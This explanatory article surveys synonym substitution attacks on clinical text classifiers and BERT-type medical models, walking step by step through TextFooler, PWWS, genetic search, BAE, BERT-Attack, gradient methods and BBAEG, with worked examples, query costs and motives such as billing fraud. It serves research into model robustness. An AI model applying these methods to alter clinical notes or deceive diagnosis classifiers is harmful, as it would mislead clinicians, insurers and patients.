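# Synonym substitution attacks on clinical text classifiers and medical language models

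## What is a synonym substitution attack, and why aim one at clinical text?

A synonym substitution attack replaces a few words of a text with words of similar meaning until a model that sorts texts into categories changes its answer. Suppose a patient's record contains the sentence "Patient developed hives after the second dose of amoxicillin," and a model that screens notes for drug side effects labels it "side effect present". An attacker then replaces "hives" with "urticaria", the medical name for the same rash, and the label changes to "no side effect", even though a doctor would read both sentences as the same report.

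The model in this example is a clinical text classifier, which assigns a label to medical text. Research on attacks against such models is part of the wider study of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a machine-learning model err. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, date the first formal description of such inputs to 2004, when researchers studied how spammers got past spam filters. Spammers added innocent text to their messages or replaced telltale words with synonyms.

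### The formal definition

Let f be the classifier, x a text and y its correct label, and suppose that f classifies x correctly, so f(x) = y. Let S(x) be the set of permitted rewrites of x. The attack searches S(x) for a text x′ with f(x′) ≠ y. It succeeds on x if it finds one and fails if it runs out of rewrites or time first.

Most of the difficulty is in defining S(x), which researchers usually build word by word. Each word w gets a candidate set S(w) of words or phrases that may replace it, and S(x) contains every text made by keeping or replacing each word. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) fills S(w) with the k nearest words in an embedding space, a numerical map on which words with similar uses lie close together. *SEP-Attack* (2026) allows replacements only for nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and adds a limit d(x′, x) ≤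 ε, where d measures how far the new text is from the original and ε is a maximum the attacker sets in advance. Even small candidate sets produce a very large S(x). Ten replaceable words with five candidates each give 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, possible texts, so attacks rely on search shortcuts.

The formula does not guarantee that x′ means the same as x, because the set S(x) is only a proxy for sameness of meaning and can be a poor one. Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) point out in their survey, *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, that ordinary word embeddings place some antonyms close together, such as "fast" and "slow". A candidate set that offered "hypotension" for "hypertension" would satisfy the definition and reverse the finding. An attack can therefore succeed formally even if a clinician would read the altered note differently.

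The condition f(x′) ≠ y describes an untargeted attack, which succeeds if it produces any wrong label. A targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label. With only two labels the goals are the same, as Roth and colleagues note. The difference matters for a classifier that chooses among dozens of diagnosis codes, because a person who wants a higher payment needs a specific code and gains little from a random mistake.

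### The texts, the tasks and the models

Two of the tasks that researchers attack most often use discharge summaries, which hospitals write when a patient leaves. In diagnosis coding, the model assigns codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which hospitals use for records and billing. In 30-day readmission prediction, it estimates whether the patient will be back in hospital within a month. Other models classify pathology reports, which describe what a pathologist saw in a tissue sample, by features such as tumour type. For reports of drug side effects, the model decides whether a sentence describes a reaction to a medicine.

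Much of the work on discharge summaries uses MIMIC-III, a publicly available collection of records from patients admitted to intensive care. *Utilizing Multimodal Feature Consistency to Detect Adversarial Examples on Clinical Summaries* (Wang, Park and colleagues, 2020) studies readmission using MIMIC-III data on 34,560 patients, with 2,963 positive readmission labels and 48,150 negative ones. Because fewer than 6% of the labels are positive, a model that always predicted "no readmission" would be right more than 94% of the time without identifying any readmissions. Researchers have also used MIMIC-III to test large language models. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* tests three GPT models on 1,200 patient notes from the collection, though its attacks change the prompt or the model's training rather than the wording of the notes.

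Clinical BERT, the classifier that Wang and colleagues attacked, is an encoder model, which turns text into vectors (lists of numbers). Developers then fine-tune the model on labelled examples so that it can classify text. Google released BERT, the original model in this family, in 2018. BioBERT was trained further on biomedical articles, and Clinical BERT on hospital notes. Most attack experiments on clinical text date from 2020 to 2023 and use models of this type and size. These models are far from perfect even without an attack. On unaltered discharge summaries, Clinical BERT reached an AUC of 0.768, meaning it ranked a randomly chosen readmitted patient above a randomly chosen other patient about 77% of the time.

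### What the attacker can see

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters or gradients. Text-FGM, one of the two attacks Wang and colleagues ran, is a white-box attack. It computes the gradient of the model's error with respect to the input vectors, which gives the direction that raises the error fastest. It moves the vectors a small step in that direction, then looks up the nearest real words. Wang and colleagues applied the step to one word at a time, starting with the most important, to change as few words as possible.

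A black-box attack uses only the model's outputs. TextFooler, a widely used example, submits altered versions of the text and measures how the probability of the current label changes. The attack is harder when the system returns only a label, and harder still when the attacker cannot query the system beforehand. An attacker who cannot query it must rely on transfer, which means training or borrowing a substitute model, finding altered texts that fool it, and submitting those to the real target. *SEP-Attack* does this with several substitute models and counts a success if any text in a batch fools the target.

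Attacks are usually less effective when the attacker has less access to the model. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) measured this on medical images in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*. White-box attacks with faint, computed noise cut accuracy to 0% on all three classifiers. When they computed the same kind of noise on a separately trained copy and transferred it, accuracy fell to 0.01% for retinal photographs but only to 37.9% for photographs of skin lesions. These results don't directly measure attacks on text, where an attacker changes whole words rather than slightly shifting colours.

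The black-box setting is more realistic for hospitals. According to *SoK*, a survey of security research on healthcare AI (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), clinicians and nurses usually have only black-box access, but they can query the model and control its input. White-box results are more useful to a developer who wants to know the worst case.

### How researchers count success

Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 test texts correctly before an attack and 36 after it. After-attack accuracy is the share of all test texts classified correctly after the attack, here 36%. Attack success rate is the share of initially correct predictions that the attack made wrong, here 44 of 80, or 55%. The two measures can give different impressions of the same model. A weaker classifier that fell from 45 correct to 36 would also have an after-attack accuracy of 36%, but an attack success rate of only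 20%. If a study reports only one of these measures and omits the clean accuracy (the accuracy before the attack), readers can't calculate the other.

The perturbation rate is the share of words that the attack changed. Some studies measure it after the attack, while Wang and colleagues capped it in advance at 4%, 8% and 16%. Even a small percentage can mean many replacements in a long document. In a 1,500-word discharge summary, 8% is 120 words.

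Many studies also count the queries that an attack needs. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) explains that long texts require many queries because the common greedy method uses one query per word just to find out which words matter. For the same 1,500-word summary, that means 1,500 queries before the first replacement, and an insurer or hospital might well notice them.

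### Misspellings and insertions are different attacks

Synonym substitution replaces a word with a correctly spelled synonym to test whether a model treats two names for the same thing alike. An attacker could instead misspell "hives" as "hvies", or keep the word and insert a harmless phrase next to it. Those changes can also make a classifier fail, but they test different things. A misspelling, for example, tests how the model handles a word it can no longer recognize.

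In an early clinical study, *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems for ICD-9 Code Assignment*, Raja and Tuwani (2020) used typos to attack models that assign the 50 most frequent diagnosis codes to discharge summaries. Using gradient information, they altered fewer than 3% of the words and significantly affected the baseline model's performance, though they call these results preliminary. The study is evidence that typos can disrupt coding models, but it doesn't show whether synonyms can.

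Defences against the two kinds of attack also differ. Wang and colleagues compared Text-FGM with DeepWordBug, an attack that swaps, replaces or deletes letters. Texts altered by DeepWordBug contained visibly more misspelled words than clean ones, so a spelling checker could flag many of them. With Text-FGM, the number of misspellings in altered texts was hard to distinguish from the number in clean ones. Even DeepWordBug's changes are harder to detect in clinical notes than in ordinary prose, because the notes are full of genuine misspellings and abbreviations.

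### Who would do this, and has anyone?

The most commonly cited motive is money. In the United States, the payment for a patient's care often depends on the diagnosis codes in the record, and some providers already "upcode", meaning they bill for a more expensive service or condition than the true one. Finlayson and colleagues cite an estimate that medical fraud cost as much as $272 billion in 2011. They expected insurers to start asking for algorithmic confirmation of diagnoses, and warned that an attacker could then choose words that are "individually truthful" but together produce an unusually high payment. Insurers, in turn, benefit from labels that justify paying less.

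An attacker may want to help a patient rather than make money. In their 2019 article, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues imagine a doctor who is certain that a patient needs an opioid painkiller, but a risk model will block the prescription. Certain phrases in the note might get it approved. In their hypothetical example, a standard illustration of the attack, changing "back pain" to "lumbago" and "alcohol abuse" to "alcohol dependence" lowers the predicted risk of opioid abuse from high to low. "Lumbago" is a fair synonym for "back pain", but alcohol abuse and alcohol dependence were long separate diagnoses, so a doctor who wrote one for the other would have changed the patient's history.

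Patients may also have reasons to manipulate clinical text. Chang and colleagues mention people who want to avoid a stigmatised diagnosis or move up a waiting list for surgery, and who supply some of their own data, increasingly through telemedicine. Wang and colleagues argue that clinical summaries are at higher risk than other parts of the record because third-party dictation systems often produce them, while an attacker would struggle to alter the matching laboratory values and vital signs as well. AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note, have since given outside firms a larger role in producing this text. HiddenLayer's *The Silent Global Breach* (2026) describes how the security company's researchers took two hours to find a severe chain of weaknesses in a widely used scribe. This is a vendor's account of its own work, and the weaknesses involved hidden instructions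 to the AI and a faulty PDF service, not synonyms, but it makes it more plausible that an outsider could gain access to the text of a note.

No real synonym substitution attack on a clinical system appears to be on record. Finlayson and colleagues wrote in 2019 that nobody had yet found a sophisticated adversarial attack in health care, although cruder manipulation of billing codes was common. Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, illustrate adversarial inputs with a made-up question about aspirin in which look-alike Cyrillic letters replace some of the Latin ones, and they report no case of an attacker rewording a clinical note. Poisoning is a related threat in which someone plants false records that later become training data. Researchers interviewed by Karolinska Institutet (2026) stressed that their poisoning scenarios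 were hypothetical.

The lack of reported attacks is weak evidence of safety, since a successful attack would leave a note that reads normally and nobody would have much reason to check it. But there are also easier ways to commit fraud. Chang and colleagues cite a United States case in which prosecutors charged 193 people over schemes with $1.6 billion in actual losses. They also list billing for services the patient never received as one method dishonest practitioners use, and a practitioner who can do that has little need for a search algorithm.

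### Rewording without an attacker

A second reason to study these attacks is that clinicians often use different terms for the same condition. One writes "heart attack", another "myocardial infarction" and a third "MI"; "high blood pressure" in the referral letter becomes "HTN" in the discharge summary. A classifier whose output depends on the choice of term will treat similar patients differently, even if nobody attacks it.

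An attack can expose this dependence, but it does not measure how often the dependence causes harm. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues stress that the computed noise in their image attacks would almost never arise by chance. Synonym changes are more likely to arise by accident, because a doctor could well have written some of the texts in S(x). Still, the attacker picks the most damaging text from what may be millions, rather than choosing words out of habit as a doctor does. A successful attack proves that at least one harmful rewrite exists within S(x). To learn how likely a clinician is to write one, researchers have to change the wording without searching for a failure and count how many answers change.

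## How does the attack choose which words to replace?

Most synonym substitution attacks begin by finding which words the classifier relies on, then try replacements for those words until the label changes. The published methods share most of their components. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) rebuilt 16 attacks on text models in one software library, *TextAttack*, and found that new attacks often reuse parts of older ones and add one or two new ones.

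The attack has four parts. A ranking sets the order in which the attack tries to replace words. A source supplies the candidate replacements S(w) for each word w. Constraints remove candidates that would spoil the grammar or the meaning, and a search procedure decides which of the remaining candidates to keep. Morris and colleagues count the ranking as part of the search, but it affects the result so much that it is worth treating separately.

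### TextFooler, step by step

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) presents TextFooler, a simple black-box attack intended as a baseline for later methods. TextFooler needs the probability that the classifier gives to each label.

The attack first computes the importance of every word. It deletes a word w from the text x, submits what is left, and records how far the probability of the current label y falls:

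I(w) = P(y | x) − P(y | x without w)

If the deletion alone changes the label to some other label z, the attack adds the rise in the probability of z:

I(w) = [P(y | x) − P(y | x without w)] + [P(z | x without w) − P(z | x)]

This moves words that can decide the label by themselves to the top of the list. The attack sorts the words by importance and skips stop words, which are common function words such as "the", "when" and "none". Jin and colleagues added this filter to protect the grammar. It is also useful in clinical notes, because it stops the attack from replacing the "none" in "Allergies: none".

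The attack then takes the highest-ranked word, finds its N = 50 nearest neighbours in a word-embedding space, and keeps those whose cosine similarity to it is above δ = 0.7. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and equals 1 when they point the same way. A larger N or a lower δ would give the attack more words to try, but the extra words would be looser synonyms.

TextFooler uses counter-fitted embeddings to exclude antonyms, which ordinary embeddings place close together. *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2019) explains that counter-fitting adds information about synonymy and antonymy to the vectors so that antonyms no longer count as similar words. If that information lacks a pair of medical opposites, the two words may well stay close together.

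Two further checks narrow the candidates. A part-of-speech check allows a noun, for example, to be replaced only by another noun. A sentence-similarity check then encodes the old and new texts with the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns a sentence into one vector, and requires the cosine similarity between them to exceed a preset minimum. Jin and colleagues say in their prose that this check compares the new text with the original, but their pseudocode compares it with the version just before the latest replacement. The difference could matter in a long note, where many small changes could each pass the pseudocode's check but add up to a large one. Neither version tests whether a clinician would interpret both notes the same way.

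Finally, the attack submits the text with each surviving candidate in place. If any candidates change the label, the attack stops and returns the one that leaves the text most similar to the original. If none do, it keeps the candidate that most lowers the probability of the current label, if any lower it, and moves to the next word on the list. This is a greedy search, meaning it takes the best immediate step and never undoes one. The attack fails if it reaches the end of the list with the label unchanged.

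In 2019 tests on general text, TextFooler cut a fine-tuned BERT's accuracy on IMDB film reviews from 90.9% to 13.6% by changing 6.1% of the words. Across five classification datasets, BERT's accuracy after the attack ranged from 6.6% to 19.3%.

Jin and colleagues also tested the attack with parts of it removed. BERT's accuracy on a set of short film reviews was 68.3% when the attack picked words at random and 11.5% when it picked them by importance, with the same share of words changed in both cases. Removing the sentence-similarity check had a much smaller effect on success. Accuracy on the IMDB reviews fell from 13.6% to 11.2%, and the attack needed fewer queries, but some replacements became nonsense. In a sentence about animated faces, for example, the full attack replaced "expressive" with "affective", while the attack without the check replaced it with "diction".

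Looser constraints make an attack look stronger, so Roth and colleagues warn against ranking attacks by success rate when their constraints differ. This warning applies to most comparisons between TextFooler and its successors.

### One sentence through the attack

Suppose a classifier that screens for drug side effects receives the sentence "Patient developed severe nausea after starting metformin." It assigns a probability of 0.91 to "side effect present" and 0.09 to "no side effect". All the probabilities, similarity scores and candidate words in this example are invented.

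The attack deletes each word in turn and gets these results:

| Deleted word | Probability of "side effect present" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| nausea | 0.38 | 1.06 |
| after | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| metformin | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| developed | 0.78 | 0.13 |
| starting | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| severe | 0.86 | 0.05 |
| Patient | 0.90 | 0.01 |

Deleting "nausea" changes the label, so its score includes both the 0.53 fall in the original label's probability and the 0.53 rise in the new label's. "After" has the second-highest score, but the attack skips it because it is a stop word.

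To replace "nausea", the attack takes "queasiness", "sickness", "vomiting" and "nauseous" from the embedding space. The part-of-speech check removes "nauseous" because it is an adjective. The other three pass the sentence check, although vomiting is a different symptom. The classifier's probability for "side effect present" is 0.64 with "queasiness", 0.71 with "sickness" and 0.88 with "vomiting". None is below 0.5, so the label doesn't change, and the attack keeps "queasiness" because it gives the lowest probability.

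The attack next tries "metformin", but the embedding space has no neighbour above the threshold. General-English embeddings often contain few usable substitutes for a drug name. The attack then moves to "developed" and finds "acquired", "evolved", "grew" and "formulated". The sentence check rejects "formulated" because it fits a different sense of the verb. With "queasiness" already in the sentence, "acquired" gives a probability of 0.47, "evolved" 0.44 and "grew" 0.58, so the first two change the label. "Evolved" lowers the probability further, but "acquired" keeps the sentence closer to the original, with a similarity of 0.93 against 0.88, so the attack returns "Patient acquired severe queasiness after starting metformin."

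The attack changed two of the seven words and used 14 queries: one for the original sentence, seven for the ranking and three for each of the two words it replaced. A doctor would still recognise the side effect, though few would write the sentence that way. The attack could easily have introduced a symptom that the patient did not have, because it would have chosen "vomiting" if that word had lowered the probability most.

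### PWWS ranks words by what their synonyms can do

TextFooler's ranking can put a word with no usable synonym near the top, as happened with "metformin". *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) corrects this with a method called probability weighted word saliency (PWWS), which tests the synonyms before it ranks the words.

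For each word wᵢ, the attack measures two things. The first is the word's saliency Sᵢ, which is the fall in the probability of the correct label when a placeholder for an unknown word takes the place of wᵢ. The second is ΔPᵢ, the largest fall that any single synonym of wᵢ achieves. The synonyms come from WordNet, a large lexical database of English. The score is

Hᵢ = [exp(Sᵢ) / Σₖ exp(Sₖ)] × ΔPᵢ

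The fraction in brackets is the softmax function, which turns the saliencies of all the words in the text into positive weights that add up to 1. The attack sorts the words by H and replaces each with its best synonym, in that order, until the label changes.

Suppose one word has a saliency of 0.30 and a best synonym that lowers the probability by 0.10, while another has a saliency of 0.05 and a best synonym that lowers it by 0.12. The first word's weight is exp(0.25), or about 1.28, times the second's. Since 1.28 × 0.10 is slightly more than 0.12, the attack replaces the first word before the second. The weighting is mild because saliency is a difference between two probabilities and so always lies between −1 and 1. In a long note, hiding one word usually barely changes the probability, so the weights are almost equal and the order depends almost entirely on ΔP.

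Ren and colleagues compared word orderings while keeping WordNet as the source of synonyms, which makes this a fairer test than most. Against a convolutional network on IMDB reviews, an attack that ordered words by saliency alone reduced accuracy to 9.64% and changed 14.38% of the words. PWWS reduced accuracy to 5.50% and changed only 3.81% of the words. The PWWS ordering made the attack succeed a little more often, but its main effect was to reduce the number of words changed.

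PWWS has to try every synonym of every word before it makes its first replacement, which takes many queries to the classifier. It measures each synonym's effect on the original text, so the scores may be out of date after several replacements. WordNet lists synonyms for every meaning of a word, and a plain lookup doesn't show whether "discharge" refers to fluid from a wound or to a patient going home.

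PWWS also replaces named entities, such as people, places and organisations, with others of the same type that are common in texts with a different label. These replacements are not synonyms. Changing a town's name may be harmless in a news article, but applying the rule to drug names would make a clinical note describe a different treatment.

### Genetic search keeps many versions at once

A greedy attack can miss a pair of replacements that do little separately but change the label together. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several of the best versions of the text at each step. A genetic search also keeps many versions, and it combines them.

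*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that starts with a population of 60 altered copies of the text. To make each copy, the algorithm picks a word at random, favouring words with many neighbours in the embedding space. It finds the word's eight nearest neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings and discards any more than 0.5 away. It then uses a language model to select the four that best fit the surrounding words. Of those, it chooses the one that most raises the probability of the label the attacker wants.

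That probability is also the copy's fitness. If the fittest copy receives the target label, the search ends. Otherwise, the algorithm keeps that copy unchanged for the next generation and creates the other 59 from pairs of parents. It picks each pair at random, favoring fitter copies. It then builds a child by taking each word at random from one parent or the other, and makes one more replacement in the child. In the metformin example, a copy with "queasiness" and a copy with "acquired" could produce a child with both words, even if neither parent was the best of its generation. The search stops after at most 20 generations, and for film reviews it may change at most 20% of the words.

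Against an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text word by word, the genetic attack succeeded on 97% of IMDB reviews and changed 14.7% of the words on average. A greedy attack built from the same replacement step succeeded on 52% and changed 19%. Since both attacks used the same candidate replacements, the improvement must come from how the genetic attack searches among them.

Genetic search performed differently in two later comparisons. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, found it much weaker than TextFooler against BERT. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method*, found that an improved genetic search, which can replace the same word more than once, was the strongest attack they tried on convolutional and recurrent networks. They did not test TextFooler, so the two results do not contradict each other.

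The method needs only the classifier's outputs, although Wang and colleagues list it as a white-box attack in their study of readmission prediction. Its main drawback is the number of queries it makes. Many copies in the population are identical, and Morris and colleagues made the attack about five times faster by storing the classifier's earlier outputs.

### BAE and BERT-Attack let a language model propose the words

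TextFooler uses a word embedding that gives each word one position, whatever sentence it appears in. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) gives the example "The restaurant service was poor", where a method that ignores context may replace "poor" with "broke". Such a method could make the same replacement in a note about a patient with a poor appetite.

BAE ranks words by the effect of deleting each one, as TextFooler does. It then hides the chosen word and takes the 50 most likely replacements from BERT, a masked language model, which is trained to fill in hidden words. It discards candidates that fail a part-of-speech check or bring sentence similarity below 0.8, then chooses greedily among the rest, as before. BAE can also insert new words next to existing ones, but that version is no longer a substitution attack.

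The guesses fit the grammar and context, but they need not have a similar meaning to the hidden word. Garg and Ramakrishnan give the example of "the food was good", where BERT may well propose "bad". In "small pleural effusion", "large" would fit equally well. Only the sentence-similarity check can keep such a guess out of the final text, and it may miss the change because the two sentences differ by a single word.

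Human raters mostly found BAE's altered texts more natural than TextFooler's. Against BERT, though, the substitution version of BAE was the weaker attack on all four sentiment datasets. On IMDB, BERT's accuracy was 46% under BAE and 32% under TextFooler. Garg and Ramakrishnan suggest that BAE's proposed words may not disturb the classifier's internal representations much, because the classifier and the model proposing the words had the same parameters before fine-tuning. They did not test this explanation, but if it is right, clinical classifiers that started out as BERT may have a similar advantage against BAE.

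BERT-Attack ranks words by masking them instead of deleting them. It uses the same kind of model to find candidate replacements, but leaves the original word visible. Li and colleagues explain this choice with the sentence "I like the cat." If "cat" is hidden, "dog" is just as plausible a guess. With all the words visible, a single run of BERT gives the K most likely words for every position, so the attack does not have to run the model again for each replacement.

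Li and colleagues say that BERT's predictions do not separate synonyms from antonyms, even when the original word is left visible. They remove antonyms with a dictionary, but only for sentiment tasks. On a diagnosis-coding model, the same method would have no filter to stop "hypotension" from replacing "hypertension".

Rare words are also harder for BERT-Attack to replace. BERT's vocabulary has no single entry for them, so its tokenizer splits them into pieces. If a word has t pieces and each has K candidate replacements, there are Kᵗ combinations to rank for fluency. With K = 50, a four-piece term has 6.25 million combinations. Many medical terms are rare in general text, which is one reason to take their synonyms from a medical vocabulary instead.

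*Breaking BERT* (2025), a study of gradient attacks on models that classify the sentiment of tweets, still presents both attacks as prior work.

### Text-FGM follows the gradient

A white-box attacker can avoid much of this trial and error. In Text-FGM, the attack that Wang and colleagues used against Clinical BERT, the step that shifts a word's vector v along the gradient is

v′ = v + η · g / ‖g‖

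Here g is the gradient of the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. Dividing g by its length, ‖g‖, leaves only its direction, and η sets the step size. The attack then replaces the original word with the real word nearest to v′.

Invented two-dimensional vectors can show how the meaning gets lost. Let "hives" lie at (0.20, 0.50), "urticaria" at (0.25, 0.60) and "beehives" at (0.75, 1.20). If the gradient points in the direction (0.6, 0.8) and η is 1, the shifted vector is (0.80, 1.30), and the nearest real word is "beehives". A much smaller step would leave the vector closest to "hives", so the word would not change. Roth and colleagues note that unmodified methods of this kind generally have trouble keeping a text coherent.

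The fast gradient projection method (FGPM) of Wang, Yang and colleagues also uses the gradient, but it considers only words within a distance of 0.5 of the original in a counter-fitted space. It scores each candidate vector u by (u − v) · g, which estimates how much the replacement would raise the loss. In the invented example, FGPM excludes "beehives", which is 0.89 away from "hives", but keeps "urticaria" and gives it a score of 0.11.

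FGPM scores every candidate for every word with one gradient calculation, whereas PWWS requires a separate query for each candidate. FGPM was about 20 times faster than the fastest earlier attack it was compared with, and about as effective. Its scores are estimates, based on the assumption that the loss changes linearly between the original word and its replacement. Roth and colleagues describe a compromise in which the attacker uses the gradient to shortlist words and then checks them directly.

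### How many queries a discharge summary takes

For a hypothetical discharge summary of 2,500 words, ranking the words takes 2,500 queries. If TextFooler then tries to replace 8% of them, that is 200 words with up to 50 candidates each, or up to 10,000 more queries. At one query per second, the total of about 12,500 queries would take roughly three and a half hours.

The 10,000 is an upper limit for that many words, because the filters remove some candidates before the attack submits them. The total still seems about right, judging by measured query counts. TextFooler used 4,403 queries against BERT on news articles averaging 885 words, or about five per word. Jin and colleagues found that the number of queries grows almost in proportion to text length, so a 2,500-word summary would need about 12,400.

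Li and colleagues ran three of the attacks on the same collection of articles, which BERT classified with 97.8% accuracy before the attacks. The third column below shows their counts scaled to 2,500 words.

| Attack | Queries per 885-word article | Scaled to 2,500 words | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 1,558 | about 4,400 | 15.5% |
| TextFooler | 4,403 | about 12,400 | 19.3% |
| Genetic search | 28,508 | about 80,500 | 58.3% |

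The figures for genetic search come from only 50 articles, and the scaled numbers are only rough estimates because they rest on the assumption that a discharge summary behaves like a long news article. A summary full of drug names and abbreviations might offer fewer candidates for each word, which would reduce the number of queries per word but make the attack go further down its list of words.

PWWS, which is not in the table, would use 15,000 queries before replacing any words if each of the 2,500 words had five synonyms in WordNet. It would need 12,500 queries to test the synonyms and 2,500 to measure the saliencies.

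## How does it find substitutes for medical terms?

TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and BERT-Attack take candidate replacements from general-English sources. For a medical term, those sources often provide no substitute, or one that means something else. Attacks designed for medical text instead look terms up in a medical vocabulary, which lists different names for the same disease or drug.

### Why general sources fail

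Many medical terms span several words. *BBAEG* (Mondal, 2021) gives the example of "colorectal adenoma", a benign growth in the bowel. A masked language model replaces one token at a time, so it fails to produce a correct synonym for the whole phrase. The same problem arises with "myocardial infarction", whose everyday name is "heart attack". Replacing one word at a time would require an intermediate phrase such as "myocardial attack", which a general thesaurus is unlikely to suggest because "attack" on its own is not a synonym of "infarction".

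Single-word terms can be just as hard to replace. Abdollahi, Gao and colleagues (2021) point out in *Substituting clinical features using synthetic medical phrases* that general dictionaries such as WordNet lack some medical words and acronyms. General embeddings have a similar gap, which is why the attack in the earlier example found no substitute for "metformin". Training an embedding on medical text would improve its coverage, but drugs for the same disease appear in similar sentences, so the nearest neighbours of "metformin" might well be other diabetes drugs rather than synonyms.

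Abbreviations have the opposite problem, because they often have too many meanings. *Exploiting MeSH indexing in MEDLINE to generate a data set*, a paper on ambiguous medical words, gives the example of "cold", which can mean a low temperature, the common cold, a sensation of cold, a homeopathic remedy or chronic obstructive lung disease. Readers can tell which one the writer meant only from the surrounding text.

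A vocabulary lookup can badly distort a phrase when it picks the wrong sense of a word, as Abdollahi and colleagues' own method shows. They replaced phrases with the names that a medical vocabulary gave for them, to create extra training documents rather than to attack a classifier. "Nk cells" correctly became "natural killer cells". But in "il 12", short for the immune protein interleukin 12, "il" became "illinois (geographic location)", and a "swift response" became a "family apodidae response process", after the family of birds that includes swifts. Abdollahi and colleagues acknowledge that some of the extra documents look like nonsense to humans. The documents still improved the classifiers overall, but an attack can tolerate fewer such errors.

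### How medical vocabularies group names

Abdollahi and colleagues used the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a vocabulary that the US National Library of Medicine maintains. Its main component, the Metathesaurus, combines many existing vocabularies and groups their terms by meaning. Each meaning is a concept with its own identifier. The library's *Unique Identifiers in the Metathesaurus* gives the example of headache, whose identifier is C0018681. Below the concept level, UMLS also has identifiers for groups of lexical variants, for each distinct string of characters and for each appearance of a string in a source vocabulary.

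An attack mainly needs the link between a concept and its names. In the National Library of Medicine's *The Metathesaurus*, the concept "Atrial fibrillation", an irregular heart rhythm, also includes "AF" from one source vocabulary and "AFib" from another. If c(e) is the concept that a phrase e refers to, the candidate set is

S(e) = {names of c(e)} without e itself

The attack can now replace a phrase of any length with another phrase of any length, but it still has to match the original phrase to the correct vocabulary entry, c(e). This step is called entity linking, and it failed when "il" became Illinois.

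*The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS)* (2004) counted over 2 million names for some 900,000 concepts. The National Library of Medicine's *UMLS 2026AA Release Available* (2026) gives about 18.06 million names for 3.53 million concepts, or roughly five per concept. An attacker has fewer usable names than that average suggests. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Statistics* (2025), only 61.2% of names in the previous year's release were English. That is about three English names per concept, including strings that several source vocabularies share. Some of the remaining names are too awkward for a clinical note, such as "atrium; fibrillation" for atrial fibrillation.

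Medical Subject Headings (MeSH) is one of the vocabularies in UMLS. The National Library of Medicine uses it to index medical articles, and each MeSH record lists alternative names, called entry terms, that should lead a searcher to the same articles. The library warns in *Entry Terms and Other Cross-References* that these terms "are not always strictly synonymous".

The National Library of Medicine's *Concept Structure in MeSH* explains that each MeSH record contains one or more concepts, and that only terms within the same concept are strict synonyms. The record for cardiomegaly has one concept that contains "Cardiomegaly", "Enlarged Heart" and "Heart Enlargement". A second, narrower concept contains "Cardiac Hypertrophy" and "Heart Hypertrophy". An attack that takes every term in the record will treat all five as interchangeable.

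For drugs, an attack can use DrugBank, a database of medicines. Its synonyms for clozapine, a schizophrenia drug, are "Clozapin", "Clozapina", "Clozapine" and "Clozapinum". These are forms of the same name in different languages, so all are correct, but an English-speaking doctor would rarely write any except "Clozapine".

Even a vocabulary built for medicine can supply a doubtful match. In an early study, *On Adversarial Examples for Biomedical NLP Tasks*, Araujo, Carvallo and colleagues (2020) used the medical vocabulary UMLS to replace drug and disease names with the most similar or related terms they could find. They did not search for the replacement that did the most damage. In their example, "warfarin", a blood thinner, becomes "potassium warfarin", a particular salt of the drug, so the new sentence is more specific than the original.

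### BBAEG, step by step

Mondal's attack, BBAEG (Biomedical BERT-based Adversarial Example Generation), looks up substitutes for drug and disease names in a vocabulary and uses a masked language model to replace other words. It is a black-box attack that uses the classifier's probabilities. Mondal tested it on classifiers that decide whether a tweet or a sentence from a medical case report mentions a drug side effect.

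One of the case-report sentences reads "Successful challenge with clozapine in a history of pulmonary eosinophilia ailment." In pulmonary eosinophilia, white blood cells called eosinophils collect in the lungs. BBAEG would process the sentence as follows.

The attack uses sciSpacy, a program that finds medical terms in text, to mark drugs and diseases, which here are "clozapine" and "pulmonary eosinophilia". All other words go into a second group. Ordinary adjectives should therefore never be looked up in UMLS, which avoids many errors like the one with "swift". But the attack also treats procedures such as "appendectomy" as ordinary words, even though UMLS has names for them too.

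An entity linker matches each drug to an entry in DrugBank and each disease to one in MeSH, and the attack retrieves the synonyms listed in that entry. If the linker picks the wrong entry, all the synonyms will probably be wrong.

The attack ranks single words by importance, much as TextFooler does, but it replaces the whole entity that contains the word. If "eosinophilia" ranks first, the attack replaces "pulmonary eosinophilia" as a unit.

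**Replacing.** For a drug or disease, the attack tries the listed synonyms one by one. For any other word w, it hides the word and takes BERT's ten most likely guesses. It then keeps only those that pass two filters:

S(w) = {t among BERT's ten guesses : t has the same part of speech as w, and sim(x, x′) ≥ 0.75}

Here x is the original text, x′ is the text with t in place of w, and sim is the cosine similarity between their sentence embeddings. If any replacement changes the label, the attack returns the altered text most similar to the original.

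Mondal describes these filters only for BERT's guesses. The task definition requires the finished text to be similar to the original, but the pseudocode shows no similarity check before the attack submits a synonym from DrugBank or MeSH. The linker and the vocabulary therefore mostly determine whether a substitute for a drug or disease name preserves the original meaning.

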